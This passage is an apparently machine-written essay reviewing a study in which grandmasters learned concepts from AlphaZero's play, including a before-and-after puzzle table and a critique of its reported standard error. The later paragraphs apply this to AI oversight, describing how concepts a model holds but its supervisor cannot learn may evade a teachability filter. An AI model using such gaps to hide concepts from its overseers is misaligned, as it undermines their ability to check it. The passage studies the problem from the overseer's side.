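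The novelty filter is a clever substitute for recording a grandmaster's brain, but it shows only that a direction is more prominent in AlphaZero's games than in human ones, as AlphaZero's network represents them. A grandmaster may understand an idea that seldom comes up in play. The candidates also came from AlphaZero's games, which probably gave those games an advantage in the reconstruction.

### What the grandmasters learned

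Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
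| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a sensible central square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further, to provoke the opponent into advancing a pawn, and then retreated to the square that the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the opposing king, and a later queen sacrifice worked only because of that weakness. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before studying the solutions and two of four afterwards.

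Scores improved for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. If the eight gains, three zeros and two losses are whole numbers that add up to 11 puzzles, the standard error across concepts is at least 0.32. The average gain is still well above zero, but the evidence for it is weaker than it would be with a standard error of 0.12.

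The grandmasters may also have learned something more general, such as to look harder for strange moves after seeing a few of AlphaZero's solutions. Unlike the student networks, they had no comparison group that trained on random positions. Schut and colleagues raise the possibility of such priming, though they think it less likely with players who routinely search for unusual ideas, and they call the study a proof of concept.

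### Confirming a concept one lacks

Chess made this test possible because centuries of recorded games give a rough picture of what people know, and the result of a game shows whether a plan works. The researchers could therefore confirm that a concept was useful without being able to name it. They admit that it isn't clear exactly what the puzzles for the bishop concept have in common.

The test is less informative about whether the grandmasters lacked the concepts beforehand. Someone who fails four puzzles and then solves two after studying a few examples may have had most of the idea already, since a person who lacked the concept would probably need more examples to learn it. Schut and colleagues note that the discovered concepts often combine familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways, so such a concept may have been present but unused.

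This creates a problem for any overseer who confirms concepts by teaching them to the supervisor. If the supervisor learns a candidate quickly, it was probably close to having the concept already. A candidate it can't learn may be a concept far beyond it or a meaningless direction, and a teachability filter discards both. The most alien concepts, which the overseer has the most reason to worry about, are therefore the hardest to tell from noise.

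The grandmasters' scores measured agreement with AlphaZero, which counts as learning only because there is independent evidence that AlphaZero's moves are good. If a model advised a government on long-term policy, or judged whether a summary of evidence was fair, there might be no result to check for years, or ever. A supervisor who came to agree with the model more often might then have learned a real concept or only the model's mistakes.

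Many tasks fall between these extremes, and programming is closer to chess. An overseer who can't interpret a candidate feature can still run the programs on which it is active. If the supervisor approved those programs and they fail more often than equally rare or complex programs on which the feature is inactive, then the feature tracks something that the supervisor's verdicts don't reflect. The developer could send such programs for extra tests before anyone had worked out that the feature stood for running time.
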